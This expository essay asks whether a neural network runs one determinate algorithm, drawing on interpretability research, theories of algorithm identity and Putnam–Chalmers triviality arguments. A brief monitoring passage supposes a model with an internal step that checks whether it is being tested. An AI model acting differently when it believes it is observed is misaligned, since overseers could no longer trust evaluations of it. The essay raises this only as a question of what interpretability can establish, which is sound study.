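# Does a neural network run one particular algorithm? The claim, the arguments and the evidence

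## The claim that a network runs one algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the program does well on a collection of examples. Because no one wrote the steps the network follows, the people who build it usually do not know how it reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, and they often describe their aim as recovering the algorithm a network runs, meaning the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output.

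Anyone who speaks of *the* algorithm a network runs assumes that there is exactly one, and that it is a fact about the network rather than a description a researcher chose. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers defend this assumption, and others reject it.

### Weights, functions and algorithms

A typical network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a fixed rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) gives the textbook definition of a network as a function whose parameters, the weights and biases, get their values from training. Researchers often call both "weights". After training,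 the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Together with the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), the weights determine what the network computes.

The input-output function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. For an image classifier, it would be an enormous table listing every possible grid of pixel values with its label. The table leaves out whatever happens in between. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes a function, which only relates inputs to outputs, from an algorithm, which lays out the procedure for getting from one to the other.

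In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, the philosopher John Morrison (2024) considers a network that learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two, which is 2x+2, or it might add one and then double the sum, which is 2(x+1). Both procedures give the same output for every number, but the intermediate value is 2x in the first and x+1 in the second.

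| Input | Value on the way in 2x+2 | Value on the way in 2(x+1) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The algorithms 2(x+1) and 2x+2 give the same output for every input, so checking outputs can't tell them apart. The usual proposal, which Morrison finds in both the philosophy of computation and mechanistic interpretability, is to look inside the network. On this proposal, a network implements 2(x+1) only if some part of it corresponds to x+1, and it implements 2x+2 only if some part corresponds to 2x.

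A network of each kind needs only one unit between input and output. In one, the middle unit multiplies by 2 and the output unit adds 2. In the other, the middle unit adds 1 and the output unit multiplies by 2. Given the input 3, the middle activation is 6 in the first network and 4 in the second. So far, the two networks clearly run different algorithms under the usual proposal. But halving the first network's middle activation and adding 1 gives exactly x+1 for every input. Whether that network has a part "corresponding to" x+1 therefore depends on how much re-expression the word "corresponding" permits. Disagreement about this is a large part of the dispute over implementation, the relation that holds when a network carries out a given algorithm.

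Less trivial systems can also share a function while differing inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) contains a proof about two small systems of noisy two-state units. In one, each of four units takes its next state from the parity of the other three. In the other, the units form a chain and each copies its neighbour. After two time steps, the influence of the other units in the parity system cancels out, leaving a noisy copy of the input, which is also what the chain produces. In both systems the output equals the input with probability 0.577616, whatever the starting state. Yet a measure of how integrated a system is gives 0.28 bits for the parity system and zero for the chain. Their input-output behaviour matches at a delay of two steps but differs at one or three. Whether two systems have the same function therefore depends on the choice of what to count as the output and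 when to read it.

Algorithms are supposed to be more specific than functions, as the doubling example shows, but less specific than weights. If someone swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, the list of weights changes, but hardly anyone would say that the network now runs a different algorithm. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) compares the gap between an algorithm and its function to the gap between a network's parameters and the function they realise. The comparison is fair, but it does not settle how many sets of weights share an algorithm.

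David Marr, who worked on vision, gave the middle position its standard name in 1982, when he distinguished three levels at which one can study any machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the form in which the machine represents its inputs and outputs. The lowest level concerns the physical realisation, which Marr called the implementation level, though "hardware" is less confusing here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the scheme to neural networks. They place multiplication by the weight matrices, and the chips that carry it out, at the lowest level, and remark that formally we know nearly everything about it. We lack knowledge of the two levels above. At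 the middle level, Marr asked "what is the algorithm?", in the singular. The singular is natural enough for a machine that engineers designed with a procedure in mind, but nobody had a procedure in mind for a trained network.

### Four parts of the claim

The claim that a network runs one particular algorithm combines four assertions:

1. Existence: the network implements some algorithm that is simpler than the network itself.
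2. Uniqueness: it implements only one.
3. Observer-independence: which one it is does not depend on who asks or what they want to know.
4. Distinctness: the algorithm is neither the weights nor the input-output function.

Existence fails if a network has no compact procedure inside it. Morrison's network might have memorised four outputs one by one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the whole claim, grant that some models memorise or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that one could call the network's own sequence of matrices an algorithm, with each matrix operation as a primitive step. A succinct description is a stronger requirement, and the same work gives a reason not to expect one for generic settings of the weights. Training does not produce generic settings, so trained networks could still have compact algorithms, but the claim that they do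 needs evidence.

The claim that a network runs one particular algorithm would fail if two complete and incompatible algorithms accounted for the same activations equally well, and nothing in the network favoured either. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and found that small changes to the training set-up led to qualitatively different algorithms. This is consistent with the claim, since each network could still run exactly one. They also found networks that had learned several solutions in parallel. This is harder to reconcile with the claim, though a defender can reply that the algorithm is then the combination of those solutions.

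Observer-independence can fail even where uniqueness seems to hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one never interprets a network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. Suppose a single account fits best at each scale, but the best account changes with the scale. Then anyone who fixes a scale will find one algorithm, but people who fix different scales will find different ones.

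Distinctness requires the algorithm to be something other than the network's weights or its input-output function. A network has exactly one set of weights and one input-output function, and neither depends on the observer. Calling either one "the algorithm" would therefore trivially satisfy uniqueness and observer-independence, without describing anything at the level between them.

### How far researchers assume it

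*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) summed up an early programme for studying the connections between neurons as "we can find meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". The word "find" presupposes that the algorithms exist and suggests that they do not depend on the observer. The plural "algorithms" leaves open whether a network runs only one.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, goes further. It says that networks "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms", which transform activations through a series of steps, and that different parts of the network learn different steps. Reverse engineering then means breaking the network into components, forming hypotheses about what each component does, and testing those hypotheses. The review asks how best to carve a network "at its joints",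 that is, where it naturally divides. This is a qualified version of the full claim. The review introduces the picture as one way of thinking about networks, and the carving is "for the purposes of interpretability". It defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour or reach other practical goals. Someone who thought that a network had several equally good decompositions could accept most of this.

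Later definitions show the same mixture. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". "Translating" implies a single right answer less strongly than "discovering" would, since most texts have more than one acceptable translation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a family of methods that begin by listing hypotheses about the algorithms a model "could be implementing". These methods treat the hypotheses as competitors, which makes most sense if at most one of them is right. They draw on causal abstraction, a relation that holds between a network and a simpler algorithm when matching interventions on both have matching effects. The same paper says that this all-or-nothing standard is hard to apply to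 partial or imperfect explanations, which raises the question of whether any algorithm fits the network before the question of whether only one does.

Unlike the researchers in these works, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for uniqueness. They hold that a trained network which generalises, meaning it copes with inputs it never saw in training, contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned internal structures. On their account, a researcher's explanation is good, or "explanatorily faithful", to the extent that the intermediate values it gives match the network's activations layer by layer, and matching outputs is not enough.

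The argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of our theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. The argument is that networks predict new cases remarkably well, which would be a miracle if their internals did not reflect real structure in the data, so there is an explanation inside to be found. A second step applies the same reasoning to a researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activations at every layer, and holds up when someone intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if it did not approximate the ur-explanation.

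The first half is a reasonable case for existence, at least for networks that generalise well. The step to uniqueness is much weaker. In the one-unit network that doubles and then adds two, an account in terms of 2x predicts the middle activation perfectly. So does an account in terms of x+1, once one adds the rule for converting between them, and neither success is miraculous. The standard of faithfulness raises a further difficulty. Nothing matches a network's activations better than the network itself, so by this standard alone the weights would be the best explanation, and the claim of distinctness would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by also requiring explanations to compress. How much accuracy to give up for compression is then a judgement, which they accept depends on what the interpreter wants to do.

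### The positions, and what hangs on them

The first position is that a network runs one algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold it in the form just described. Their concession about the interpreter's goals need not contradict it, because there could be a single fact about what the network does and many useful ways to summarise that fact.

The second view is that a network may implement several algorithms equally well, and that there is no further fact about which one it really runs. The most direct evidence for this view comes from counting all the explanations that fit very small networks.

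The third position is that there is no algorithm to find beyond the weights and the function the network computes. Morrison lists authors who deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms, from Patricia and Paul Churchland in the 1980s to Cao and Yamins in 2021. He does not adopt their view, but he understands why they hold it. When he wrote in 2024, interpretability researchers had matched parts of a network to steps of an algorithm for only a few tasks in a few networks.

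On the fourth view, the question has an answer only relative to a purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption of "the One True Decomposition". They point to biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple event in one mechanism and, one level down, the product of another mechanism made of ion channels. Neither level is more real, they argue, and which matters more depends on the researcher's aim. They would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But the firing and ion-channel accounts are both true, one nested in the other, whereas 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are rivals at the same level. A defender of the one-algorithm view can therefore accept any number of nested levels and still insist on a single right answer at each.

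Algorithms that compute the same function give the same outputs, so which one a network runs makes no practical difference if nobody changes the network and its inputs have already been checked. But Sharkey and colleagues list several other reasons to inspect AI systems, including to watch for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, to edit a model's internal mechanisms, and to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. The algorithm matters for prediction because tests cover only a sample of inputs, and two procedures that agree on the sample may differ outside it. It matters for editing even when the functions agree everywhere. Adding 1 to the constant in the network that doubles first gives 2x+3, but the same change in the network that adds first gives 2x+4.

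Monitoring is the hardest case. Suppose an auditor explains a model's answers with an algorithm that includes a step checking whether the model is being tested. If that is the only algorithm the model implements, the finding is alarming. But if a second algorithm without that step fits the activations equally well, the auditor needs another reason to believe the first. Unless the one-algorithm view is right, there may be no fact about the network alone that provides one.

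## When two networks or programs count as running the same algorithm

All possible weight settings for a given architecture can be grouped by the algorithm they run. Settings in the same group must compute the same function. If a network's algorithm is neither its weights nor its function, some groups must contain more than one setting, since otherwise every setting would have its own algorithm. Some functions must also be computed by settings from different groups, or the algorithm would just be the function.

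Mathematicians call this kind of grouping an equivalence relation. Everything is equivalent to itself, equivalence runs in both directions, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C (transitivity). Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* groups ordinary programs this way, defining an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same. Every candidate definition falls somewhere between treating each program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. Yanofsky writes that where to draw the line is "really a subjective decision".

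### Why the weights are too fine

A simple example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unit A computes ReLU(x − 1), unit B computes ReLU(2x + 4), and the output is 6A + B. Listing B before A changes only the order of the weights. Tripling A's incoming weight and bias and dividing its outgoing weight by three changes the weights themselves, but the output stays the same for every x.

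| Version | Hidden units, in order | Output | Activations for x = 3 | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = ReLU(x − 1), B = ReLU(2x + 4) | 6A + B | 2, 10 | 22 |
| Reordered | B = ReLU(2x + 4), A = ReLU(x − 1) | B + 6A | 10, 2 | 22 |
| Rescaled | A = ReLU(3x − 3), B = ReLU(2x + 4) | 2A + B | 6, 10 | 22 |

The outputs agree for every x, not just x = 3. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Dividing the outgoing weight by c therefore cancels the factor, so (a/c)·ReLU(cwx + cb) = a·ReLU(wx + b). The factor has to be positive, since ReLU(−5) is 0 while −ReLU(5) is −5. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states more generally that rescaling works for any unit where multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Reordering works for every kind of unit.

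The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each unit can be rescaled by any positive number. Infinitely many settings of the weights therefore compute the same function. Researchers who try to recover a network's weights from its function aim to find them only up to reordering and rescaling, as in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021). A definition of "same algorithm" should ignore at least these differences.

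If reordering a network's neurons and rescaling their weights don't change its algorithm, there may be few differences left between the algorithms of networks that compute the same function. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), cite a proof that for some ReLU networks, these are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function. Any other network with the same architecture and function as one of these must then run the same algorithm.

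Any differences in algorithm between networks that compute the same function must have another source. Rolnick and Kording show that a non-negligible share of ReLU networks have further symmetries. Networks with different architectures can also compute the same function, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) connects this with pruning, the removal of unneeded parts. But the largest source is probably that researchers usually study a network on a limited range of inputs, whereas the proof concerns functions defined on all real numbers. For example, ReLU(2x) + 2 and 2·ReLU(x + 1) are equal for every positive x, but at −1 the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. If a task contains only positive numbers, the two networks compute the same function on that task.

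### Why the function is too coarse

Sorting is the standard example of one function with several algorithms. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slides each into its place among those already in order. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller.

Given 1,024 items in reverse order, insertion sort compares each item with all the earlier ones, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,023 = 523,776 comparisons. Mergesort goes through ten rounds of merging with fewer than 1,024 comparisons in each, so it needs fewer than 10,240. This agrees with the proof by the logician Yiannis Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, that mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons for n items. The philosopher Walter Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer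 science*, concludes that if both procedures were identical to the function they compute, they would be identical to each other, and one could not be faster.

Exact step counts are too fine a test, though, because they can differ between two wordings of the same algorithm. Dean counts each instruction as a step and gives (3/2)n² + (5/2)n − 4 steps for one written version of insertion sort, where n is the length of the list, but a slightly different wording would give a different formula. Computer scientists therefore usually report only how fast the count grows. It grows in proportion to n² for insertion sort and n log n for mergesort. Even the growth rate depends on what counts as a step. Dean's "TrivialSort" has a single instruction, "return the sorted list", so it takes one step however long the list is.

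Speed is less useful for telling neural networks' algorithms apart. An ordinary layered network performs the same number of multiplications and additions on every input of a given size, whatever its weights. Two networks with the same architecture therefore can't differ in their number of operations, as insertion sort and mergesort do. If they run different algorithms, the difference has to be in their intermediate values.

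### Attempts at a definition

In a lecture, *Algorithms and implementations* (2008), Moschovakis gives the name "the algorithm identity problem" to the question of when two mathematical objects represent the same algorithm. He and Yuri Gurevich, another logician, have worked out the most detailed answers.

Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, doubts that any definition can cover all algorithms, because people keep inventing new kinds, such as parallel and quantum ones, much as mathematicians kept inventing new kinds of number. But he thinks a definition is possible for the classical kind, which proceeds in steps of limited size. Such an algorithm moves from state to state. Its states, its starting states and the rule for getting from each state to the next specify it completely. An abstract state machine is a program that describes such an algorithm at whatever level of detail its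 author chooses, so one step might be a subtraction or a whole long division.

Gurevich proved that every algorithm of the classical kind has an abstract state machine with the same states, starting states and transitions. This match is called behavioural equivalence, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, explain why it does not settle the identity problem. It does not take into account what happens inside a step. In their example, one program follows a path through a decision tree and looks up six yes-or-no answers. Another looks up all 63 answers in the tree and has a separate instruction for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. Both finish in a single step with the same result, so they are behaviourally equivalent unless the programs are rewritten so that their states record the extra work. The relation can also be too strict, since renaming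 a variable gives a program that is not behaviourally equivalent to the original.

Moschovakis objects to identifying algorithms with machines. The equations that define mergesort specify sorting both halves of a list and merging them, but not which half to sort first. A compiler, which turns such equations into machine instructions, might have the machine sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once. These choices give different machines, and Moschovakis asks which of them *is* mergesort. His proof of the limit on comparisons doesn't depend on the order. He concludes that the algorithm is the system of equations itself, treated as a mathematical object he calls a recursor. Two recursors represent the same algorithm if you can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and replacing the sets of values they range over with exact copies.

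This handles the two halves of mergesort well, but Gurevich thinks that a system of equations leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by an algorithm. Dean objects that the relation is still too fine. Anyone who writes an informal procedure as a recursor must make arbitrary choices about how to represent its data, and different choices can give recursors that do not match. Dean quotes Moschovakis conceding that many useful transformations of algorithms do not preserve the relation.

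In 1971 the computer scientist Robin Milner proposed that two programs realise the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, performing the same "important" computations in the same order on corresponding data. Of the proposals, this is the closest to what interpretability researchers do. Dean argues that no general rule can determine which computations are important. If every step has to match, programs that differ only in trivial details of implementation count as different algorithms. If any sequence of steps may match any other, only the start and end have to match, so all programs that compute the same function count as the same algorithm. A rule between these extremes has to divide each program's steps into meaningful blocks, and Dean thinks people can do this only after deciding which algorithm the programs implement.

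Mergesort also shows that Milner's requirements can conflict. Sorting a list of eight items takes seven merges. A program that always does the leftmost available merge finishes sorting the left half on its third merge, while one that always does the rightmost finishes it on its sixth. Programmers would normally call both programs mergesort, but matching their merges in order would match operations on different data, while matching operations on the same data wouldn't preserve the order.

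### The case against any single definition

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that captures when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues argue that none can exist because the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm" is not definite enough.

One difficulty is that competent people disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. The modern version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, which gives the answer 6. Euclid's own version only subtracts, going from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtracting version takes more steps, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. Rewriting both in a more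 basic programming language doesn't settle the question. On a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with numbers written as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that differences in purpose matter more than differences of opinion when people judge whether two programs run the same algorithm. In their example, one program computes g, another computes f, and someone wants f(g(x)). That person can compute all of g(x), store it, and then run f on it, or can recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it instead of storing it. The first method is fast but can need a lot of memory, and the second is slower but needs very little. Someone programming a small device would call these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might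 call the choice an implementation detail.

Even for one person with one purpose, "is the same algorithm as" may not be an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. A slight change in the permitted stack size hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if each small change preserves the algorithm, transitivity implies that mergesort and insertion sort are the same, although they are the standard example of two different algorithms for one function.

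This argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and it has the same limits. It shows that no equivalence relation fits everyday judgements of sameness, but someone could still adopt a strict definition and say that each change of stack size gives a slightly different algorithm. Udi Boker similarly suggested to Blass and colleagues that behavioural equivalence is the right relation, provided one really ignores what happens inside a step. They answered that this would separate the versions of Euclid's algorithm, which people can reasonably regard as one algorithm. That objection works only if the definition is meant to match ordinary usage. A defender of the one-algorithm view might accept a definition that departs from that usage, but would have to explain why one strict definition is better than another.

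Some papers settle for less than a single strict definition. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) assumes only that there is a family of equivalence relations, each of which captures the intuitive notion to some degree. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between programs. A distance handles the exam papers well, since many small steps can add up to a large one, but we would still have to decide how far apart two programs must be before they run different algorithms. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) keeps a strict definition and identifies an algorithm with a set of traces, or records of what happens during a run. Whether two programs run the same algorithm then depends on what a trace records.

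Dean also rejects the view that algorithms are mathematical objects, but he does not think this is a problem for computer science. Computer scientists want to know whether a procedure is correct and how fast it is, and they can prove both for a particular implementation. Whether two implementations are "the same algorithm" is largely a matter of convention, and no mathematical result depends on it. Interpretability researchers can't set the question aside so easily, because they start with the implementation and hope to report the algorithm.

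### The forward pass as the algorithm

Every network carries out a forward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation of its activations from input to output. This procedure fits Moschovakis's definition of an abstract machine. The states are the activations at each layer, the transition rule applies the next layer's weights, and the process stops at the last layer. On this view, a network's algorithm is its forward pass, which is exact and open to inspection.

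It is then trivial that a network runs an algorithm, because even one that has memorised its answers has a forward pass. It does not follow that the algorithm is unique, since a step could be a layer, a unit, a single multiplication or even the whole network. Sun and Toneva point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one can always describe a network as a causal model with a single variable, whose value is the output, as with TrivialSort.

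Whether the forward pass differs from the weights depends on when two forward passes count as the same. If their states must match exactly, the algorithm is nearly the same thing as the weights. The three versions of the small ReLU network would then run three different algorithms, because their activations differ.

Moschovakis's definition of isomorphic machines is looser, and allows any one-to-one relabelling of the states that carries each step of one machine to the corresponding step of the other. Tripling A's activation is such a relabelling, so the original and rescaled networks are isomorphic. But so are the networks for 2x+2 and 2(x+1), since halving a number and adding 1 is also one-to-one.

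The relabelling can go much further. Suppose two networks of the same depth compute the same function, and neither ever gives two inputs the same activations in a hidden layer. At each layer, we can pair the activations that an input produces in one network with those it produces in the other. Among the states that the networks actually reach, this pairing is one-to-one, and each step takes paired states to paired states. The two networks therefore count as running the same algorithm, however different their weights are. For networks like these, running the same algorithm means no more than computing the same function.

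Sun and Toneva avoid speaking of a network's algorithm for a related reason. They argue that defining an algorithm independently of any level of abstraction leads to pathological definitions of sameness. They instead use "interpretation" at a chosen level, and count two interpretations as equivalent when the same networks implement both. They also turn this definition into a measured test. The result depends on how they allow activations to be matched to the interpretation's variables. If the interpretation is the network's full computation and only one matching is allowed, interpretations correspond one-to-one with weights. If it has a single variable and every matching is allowed, any network that computes the function implements it. An algorithm distinct from both the weights and the function requires a choice between these extremes, and defenders of the one-algorithm view must show that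 the network itself determines that choice.

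## Arguments that a physical system does not fix its own computation

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem long before anyone reverse-engineered a neural network. Many of them held that having a mind consists in running the right computation, a view called computational functionalism. This view assumes that there is a fact about which computations a brain runs. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam, who had once defended functionalism, argued that there is no such fact. He claimed to prove that every ordinary object, even a rock, runs every computation of a certain simple kind. A chip running a neural network is also an ordinary object, so if the proof works, no network runs one algorithm rather than another.

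### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The proof concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. The automata in Putnam's main argument have no inputs or outputs. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996) quotes and criticizes Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep disturbing it. He divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and groups the physical states the rock passes through in each interval, labeling the groups s₁ to s₇ in order. Since no state recurs, the groups don't overlap. He then defines a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b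 as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Grouped as | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock now alternates between a and b just as the automaton alternates between A and B. With a different grouping, the same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Putnam also argued that the match is causal. Given the rock's state and the outside influences on it, physics determines what the rock does next, so being in a makes it pass into b.

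John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a less detailed argument. He thought that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar under the right interpretation, so computational descriptions are relative to an observer. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* credits Ian Hinckfuss with an earlier example, in which a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if the water's states are grouped in a suitable way.

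An obvious objection is that state a is not a real state of the rock, since it groups conditions that have nothing in common except their usefulness to Putnam's argument. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. His own reply allows such groupings.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the automaton only to the states the rock happened to pass through. To implement an automaton, a system must be such that it would go from state a to state b however it had got into a. The rock fails this test, since a slightly different breeze at 12:03 might have pushed it into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam's causal argument doesn't help, because it takes as given the influences on the rock during both the present minute and the next. If those influences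 can vary, the rock's present state does not determine its next one.

An automaton also has transitions that a particular run never uses. Suppose the rule for Putnam's automaton also sends C to D and D to E. The run ABABABA never reaches C, and the grouping assigns no state of the rock to C. Putnam has matched the trace of a single run, and many automata share any given trace.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats to the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This may trouble someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on what actually happens in a brain. It threatens claims about algorithms much less, because an algorithm is a procedure for inputs in general. A trace of mergesort on one list is no different from a recording of that trace, which can't sort anything.

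Chalmers then shows that a very simple object can satisfy his own condition. Suppose an object has a clock, which reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Let [2,1] stand for the second clock state with the dial at 1. We can match [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on to the states of the automaton's run, in order. If the run misses a state C, which leads to D, we can match [1,2] to C, [2,2] to D, and so on. Every statement of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is then true, including those about C. So every object with a dial and a clock that never runs out implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each is little more than a chain of states ending in a loop.

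Inputs and outputs make things harder for Putnam, who admits that a rock can't implement an automaton that has them. He claims instead that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton. If so, a network would implement every algorithm for the function it computes, and there would be nothing to choose between them. (The old dispute over which of two equivalent grammars a speaker tacitly knows has the same shape.)

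Chalmers tests this claim on two automata. One always outputs zero. The other works out whether its input is a prime number, then outputs zero either way. Putnam's method fails to show that a machine implementing the first automaton also implements the second, because the method covers only the inputs that actually arrived. But suppose the machine also has a dial and an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. Then we can match each memory state to the state that the prime-testing automaton would have reached after the same inputs. All the counterfactuals hold, so a machine that only records its inputs and outputs zero counts as testing for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it for automata of this type.

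Always describing a system by the simplest adequate automaton would still not distinguish its algorithm from the function it computes. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one that also has that behaviour. Two machines with the same behaviour would therefore always get the same description.

### Separate parts

Chalmers thinks the problem arises because the states of a finite-state automaton have no parts. He proposes using combinatorial state automata instead. The state of a combinatorial state automaton is a list of values, each of which changes according to its own rule, which may depend on the other values. A physical system implements one only if each position in the list corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the transitions hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never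 occur.

Input memories are now much less of a problem. Suppose that three parts each record the inputs they have received, so that the input I takes [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI]. If the automaton's rule makes the first value depend on the second, changing b should change what the first part does next. It doesn't, because the first part has no record of b. Every part could instead record the whole system, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. But then the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers thinks such systems are physically impossible. He would like his definition to exclude them even in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

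Without the requirement of separate regions, "the second value is 3" could correspond to any collection of states of the whole system, and anything that implemented the automaton without parts would also implement the one with parts. Yet Chalmers concedes that the requirement is too strict for ordinary computers, which move stored values between physical locations as space becomes free. He does not say how far one can relax it before Putnam's rock again counts as an implementation.

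According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, other defenders of computational theories of mind have mostly followed the same strategy of putting extra constraints on implementation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) instead treats physical realisation as a basic notion that, like cause or knowledge, probably has no non-circular definition. That may be right, but it does little to help someone decide whether a particular network runs 2x+2 or 2(x+1).

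Chalmers replies to Searle that the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation of Wordstar, and that whether it has that organisation is an objective matter. But he accepts that a system can implement more than one automaton. Every system implements an automaton with a single state, a computer can run several programs at once, and he expects that a brain implements a large number of automata. Which of them we mention may depend on our purposes. Shagrir (2012) argues that theories designed to block Putnam's conclusion still allow a weaker one, that a single system can implement several complex automata at once. He points out that such a system might have several minds if running the right automaton were sufficient for having a mind.

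### One gate, two truth tables

*Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022) criticizes philosophers for confusing two questions, whether a system computes at all and which computation it performs. The second question is still open for devices that plainly do compute. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) illustrates this with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. In the table, "low" means 0.2 to 0.7 volts and "high" means 1.0 to 1.5 volts.

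| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the device is an AND gate. If low means true, the output is true when at least one input is, so it is an OR gate. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. None of Chalmers's conditions excludes either reading, because the gate is reliable, its behaviour is fixed for every input, and each input has its own wire.

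Fresco and colleagues describe a device in two stages. A grounding function lists its physical inputs and outputs, here the voltages, and a labelling then replaces those physical quantities with symbols. The choice of grounding function is a scientific hypothesis that can be false, so rocks and walls don't count as computing. But a device has no determinate computation if its grounding function has two labellings that use the same symbols and aren't logically equivalent.

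Some devices do not have this ambiguity, because swapping true and false throughout their tables leaves the function unchanged. NOT is one example, and logicians call such functions self-dual. Only four of the 16 functions with two true-or-false inputs are self-dual, and these just copy or negate one input. With five inputs, the share falls to one in 65,536. These proportions treat all functions as equally likely, so they are weak evidence about the functions that brains or networks compute, but they do show that making a device larger does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

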